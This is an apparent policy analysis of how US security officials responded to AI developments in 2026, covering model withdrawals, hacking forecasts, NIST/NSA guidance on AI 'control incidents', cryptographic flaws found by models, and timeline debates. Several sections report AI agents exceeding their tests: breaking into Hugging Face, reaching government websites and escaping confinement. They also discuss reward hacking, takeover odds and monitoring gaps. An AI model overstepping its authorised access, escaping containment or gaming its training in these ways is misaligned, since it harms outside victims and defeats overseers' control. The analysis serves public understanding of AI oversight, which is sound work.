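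Companies also received a warning. Agency heads must end agreements with suppliers that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). This was clearly a response to the supplier in the contract dispute.

In June, the White House gave loss of control less attention than misuse. The 2024 memorandum had also ordered tests of what models might do by themselves, but the tests in Trump's order measure skill at hacking. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) went to 15 senior officials, but not to the Commerce Secretary, whose department houses the centre that had been studying what models might do by themselves.

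### Two models withdrawn

On 12 June, ten days after Trump ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October analysis called the outcome a de facto licensing system.

The withdrawal came out of a political contest in which the government's own tests seem to have had little influence, so it does not prove that officials had become very frightened of AI. It also cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). If the government had planned the move as a security measure, it would presumably have protected its own access first.

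On 22 June, while the models were unavailable, the cyber agencies of the "Five Eyes" (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly forecast that advanced hacking abilities would become widely available within the year, whatever the companies did to restrict them. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. David Imbordino, who runs cybersecurity at the NSA, and Nick Andersen, the acting head of the civilian cyber agency CISA, both signed the forecast. The agencies cited no secret evidence, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*, but serving security officials seldom put their names to a forecast with a date.

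Within about five weeks the Chinese model Kimi K3 roughly matched the best American models, as Axios reported, and its makers let anyone download it. This only partly confirms the forecast, because general ability is not the same as hacking skill. But it exposed a gap in the June order. In August the White House told developers that its testing programme would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Testing before release matters most for these models, because their makers cannot recall them once they are out.

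At a conference that month, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said of AI companies, "We want access to all the models". Defense One could not establish whether the review programme was working yet or whether any company had submitted a model. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the programme. By then the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to study how well the model found weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Like the officials who accepted the dangers of fission and computer attack, the agency had looked early for ways to exploit the new danger.

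### The agents that left their tests

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents from its own tests. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also list an incident report from Britain's AI Security Institute and an account of Kimi K3 escaping its confinement.

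By October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing, about half of which reached somebody outside the company, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The agents reached some US State Department forms and the website of Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI told the Australian government about the website breach 84 days after it happened. The article's writer co-founded a security company, and his own count of more than 80 incidents is hard to check, but the figure of 30 comes from the companies' disclosures.

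Politicians reacted quickly. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for slowing AI down. Axios reported that Sam Altman had discussed such tools with the White House. In September, however, the Pentagon's leaders dismissed warnings of catastrophe and rejected any unilateral slowdown.

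The executive branch's most considered answer came on 16 October, when the standards agency NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling such incidents. The agencies defined an "SI control incident" (SI stands for "Super Intelligence") as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's rules or safeguards. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a computer system is the target in an ordinary cyber incident, whereas here the AI is the source of the harm. If an attacker has tricked or tampered with the agent, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the event falls outside the definition.

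In its guidance, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, carefully separates loss of control from misuse. The NSA (2026) announced the guidance with examples such as agents moving sensitive data to places where it should not be. The agency tells companies to design their safeguards on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations". It also says developers should be able to stop an agent quickly, and should confirm that they have contained it before letting it resume work.

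A sceptic can fairly object that people caused some of the July incidents. Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures. Because of a misunderstanding with a partner, its test machines were connected to the internet while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. But the agencies' examples of a control incident include an agent that exploits a weakness left by human error. Software that causes damage whenever somebody makes a mistake is hard to control, even if it is not trying to escape.

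The events of July account for only part of this, because officials had started the work before any of the incidents became public. On 30 April the NSA (2026), its Australian counterpart and others issued guidance on the "careful adoption" of AI agents. On 14 May more than 400 people attended a workshop on AI incidents, including harm from "unintended actions", according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the ten practices to the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The incidents probably made the guidance more urgent and more specific.

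The guidance is also voluntary, and it defines a control incident as something much milder than the loss of control that worries Bengio and colleagues. A single unauthorised message from an agent could count if it mattered enough, even if the agent stopped when told to.

### The accord and its deadlines

The accord of 29 September added promises. On 3 December Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for their internal controls, which will settle what the auditors should check, are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the companies must hire the auditors.

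An audit is worth little if the auditor depends on the company's goodwill. METR has access to Anthropic only because Anthropic allows it, and critics have asked whether METR can act as a check on those terms. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access much like an employee's. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts such arrangements with the strict independence expected of bank examiners. The accord could improve on them if the January standards specify who may be an auditor and what a company must show.

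It does address one weakness of the June order. A government that first looks at a model 30 days before release misses what happens earlier, and the July incidents happened during testing. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in November that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. A safety team inside the company could monitor the models during that period.

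### The forecasters of November

On 5 November METR published its finding that AI was speeding up its own development at Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions, but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping.

Several well-known forecasters then predicted earlier dates. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI, would apparently happen in 2027 after all. Paul Christiano saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones, which collected these remarks, describes such an early date as an outlier even among people who fear AI. Most of them still expect the worst risks to be a few years away.

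The argument reached military readers on 19 November, when Defense One published Croxton's (2026) *'I was seriously wrong'*. Its headline was that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year, because AI was speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. Many people in defence read Defense One daily, so the headline shows that short timelines had become a respectable subject for officers to discuss, though not that the officers believed them.

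Beliefs changed, but mostly outside government and partly within one small circle. Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, who said that some of the evidence naively implied extreme superintelligence within a year. When people who share friends and sources revise their forecasts together, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers. Mowshowitz thought many of those revising their forecasts were only catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, and that some had now gone too far. Cotra asked for much more concrete evidence, and one sceptic of the intelligence explosion objected that too much was missing from METR's redacted report.

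### Weaknesses in cryptography

Encryption protects a message by making an eavesdropper solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If someone finds a quick method, every system that relies on that problem becomes weaker at once. Repairing the software can't help, so those systems have to move to encryption built on a different problem. Governments had already begun moving to new "post-quantum" methods, which are meant to resist large quantum computers. Such computers don't exist yet, but they should be able to solve some of the problems now in use.

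On 2 December the NSA urged everyone who runs or supplies the government's most sensitive networks to speed up this switch immediately. In its own notice, it called some new discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief newsletter's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two.

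The two statements need not conflict. The milder one was about current cryptography in general, including the kind that protects shopping and banking. The NSA's statement was addressed to the owners of military and intelligence systems, whose information may have to stay secret for decades and for whom a capable foreign spy agency is a serious enough threat on its own.

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI said they had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. Each had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used cryptography and had promptly told the government. The new federal standards are unaffected, and Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote in their joint statement that the public was in no immediate danger. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. The Record reported that Britain's cyber agency, which the Americans had briefed, had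 confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

(This corrected an early misunderstanding. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* had linked the NSA's warning to a paper from Anthropic on 30 November about a theoretical attack on two of the new standards. The companies called the two matters unrelated.)

Officials agreed with this warning more clearly than with any other AI warning of the year. It helped that the NSA is a code-making agency whose own staff could judge the mathematics, and that two rival companies had found weaknesses independently. Most importantly, officials already had a remedy and had agreed to adopt it, so they were being asked only to move sooner. AFCEA reported that President Trump had ordered critical systems to switch by the end of 2030, and a deadline for the NSA's own suite of approved methods falls on 1 January,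 according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

The rear admiral who wants AI on every ship can act on such a notice immediately. The NSA tells her to list the equipment that depends on the old methods and to require the new ones in her contracts. It tells her to start with devices that check their own built-in software, because she may not be able to update them after purchase. The October guidance on control incidents is much less useful to her because she does not train or test advanced agents.

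The public has to take most of this on trust. The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Secrecy is reasonable while systems remain exposed, but it leaves outside sceptics with nothing to examine. The companies have brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027, despite the expense and difficulty, and this is the best public evidence that they believe their own finding.

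### Misuse or loss of control

Most of the year's evidence concerned computer security, and it changed officials' views on misuse much more than their views on loss of control. Mythos and the cryptographic weaknesses frightened the government because of what an enemy could do with a similar model. At a conference in September, after the July incidents, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure". He described a race in which a country that falls behind will struggle to catch up, and argued that AI had revealed old problems in cybersecurity more than it had created new ones, CyberScoop reported. His account fits an attacker with a better tool, but not an agent that attacks a company when nobody asked it to.

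The July incidents changed this among specialists. American agencies now have an official term for AI that exceeds its instructions, and its definition excludes human attackers. But they treat it as a problem for the developer to manage by containing the agent and restarting the work. Christiano, who headed safety at the government's AI testing centre until 2026 and still advises it, thinks the incidents are much more significant. He argues that the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says the main things missing were agents that saw humans as obstacles and wanted to take over completely. He would put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

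The main dispute is over the ambition that Christiano found missing. An official may accept every fact about July and still think that agents which break rules to score well on a test are a long way from agents that want power. Christiano replies that training rewards high scores, and that a model punished for cheating sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. Nobody has yet shown which tendency will prevail in stronger models, and that is a reason for more testing whichever side one finds more plausible.

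Britain's AI Security Institute went further than any American agency. In a letter to the prime minister published on 30 November, its leaders warned that AI could speed up its own development considerably in 2027, and that researchers had no reliable evidence that existing safeguards would keep stronger systems under control. According to their figures, as reported by Inc. Russia, Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The institute worries that once AI writes more code than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems check it. It admitted that it was speculating about the pace, and that much of the data came from the companies. It plans to respond with another set of voluntary standards.

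### Officials who changed their minds

It is hard to find named security officials who have clearly changed their minds. The June order conflicts with Vance's speech in Paris, but a government can change its policy without any of its members changing their minds. Kosiba, having noted that the NSA has used AI for decades, spoke in August of the "transformative change" in what AI models can do. He seems impressed by the technology, but his earlier opinion is not on record. Imbordino and Andersen committed themselves to a forecast of "months", but there is no earlier forecast to compare it with.

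Christiano is the best-documented case, since he has held government office and his forecasts became more alarming in 2026. But he had worked for years on how to control AI before he entered government, so he was not a sceptic who changed his mind. Sacks and Krishnan moved in the other direction. After GPT-5 they became more confident that AGI was far off, and Sacks still opposed the stronger version of the order after Mythos. Few officials are likely to say publicly that they were wrong, since the clearance process usually removes such admissions from official speeches.

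The survey of 111 professionals is little help here, because it closed before the July disclosures.

### The fall in AI shares

Investors were losing confidence in the same weeks that the forecasters were growing alarmed. On 5 November, the day METR published its report, the Nasdaq index fell 5.5 per cent, according to The Next Web. Over October and November an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value. Reuters reported that investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres.

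Two of those three worries are about profit and the third is about politics. A company can build a model that breaks codes and still lose money on it, much as many internet companies failed after 2000 while the internet kept spreading. The fall does support one claim of people who call AI hype, that companies exaggerate to raise money. A company short of capital also has more reason to sell hard to the Pentagon. The fall has little bearing on whether AI can hack or whether people can control it.

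The market fall has not revived the charge of hype in what the agencies publish. It might have been expected to, because White House advisers had treated one disappointing product in 2025 as a verdict on AGI. The agencies' joint statement of 2 December, which the NSA (2026) posted after two months of falling prices, described the most significant and rapid technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution. Such phrases are easy to publish and are weak evidence of what analysts tell each other in private, where the fall may have revived the charge.

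### The gap between judgement and action

In their foreword to the September survey, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner described a "gap between judgment and action" as the finding underlying all the others. They thought the national security community had largely judged AI correctly, but that this had not been enough to get the responsible institutions to act. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add that respondents clearly said no institution had a mechanism for acting on a warning sign of loss of control.

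The foreword assumes that 111 people with an interest in AI represent the whole community, which is doubtful. But the gap is real, and it has narrowed unevenly since then.

| Event | Belief | Words | Rules and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, April | Officials accepted that AI could be a dangerous hacking tool | Less mockery of safety | Early access by agreement; voluntary review; classified tests of hacking |
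| Agents leave their tests, July | Specialists alarmed; Pentagon leaders apparently unmoved | An official definition of a "control incident" | Ten voluntary practices |
| METR's report, November | Forecasters moved their dates forward | "Next year" in the defence press | No direct response from Washington so far |
| Weak cryptography, December | The US and British agencies accepted the finding | "Significant threat" | Pressure to meet existing deadlines sooner |

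If a company found its agents copying themselves onto outside computers, no official would have a clear power under the October guidance, the June framework or the accord to order a halt. The guidance advises the company to contain the agents and notify the government. The framework would let officials examine the model before release, but the company might never have meant to release it. Under the accord, the company will soon have a safety team and an auditor. The Commerce Department showed in June that it could force a company to withdraw a model, but it used an export law to do so, and the NSA lost access to the model as well. The government's testing centre, which would have to advise on such cases, still has very little money.

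Opinion and policy agree much better on nuclear weapons, largely because Congress took up the question before the events of 2026. Congress declared in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Nearly all the survey's respondents want a human to make that decision. Agreement was easy because hardly anyone had proposed letting a machine launch missiles, and because a declaration of policy is weaker than a ban.

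Keeping a human in charge of the launch decision leaves the harder question of what that person will know. Shanahan and Reiner point out that the armed forces are keeping AI out of the decision itself but bringing it into the sensors, warning systems and decision aids around it. The respondents' greatest nuclear fear was an accident, and the false report about the Chinese ship shows on a small scale how one might begin even with people in charge at every stage.
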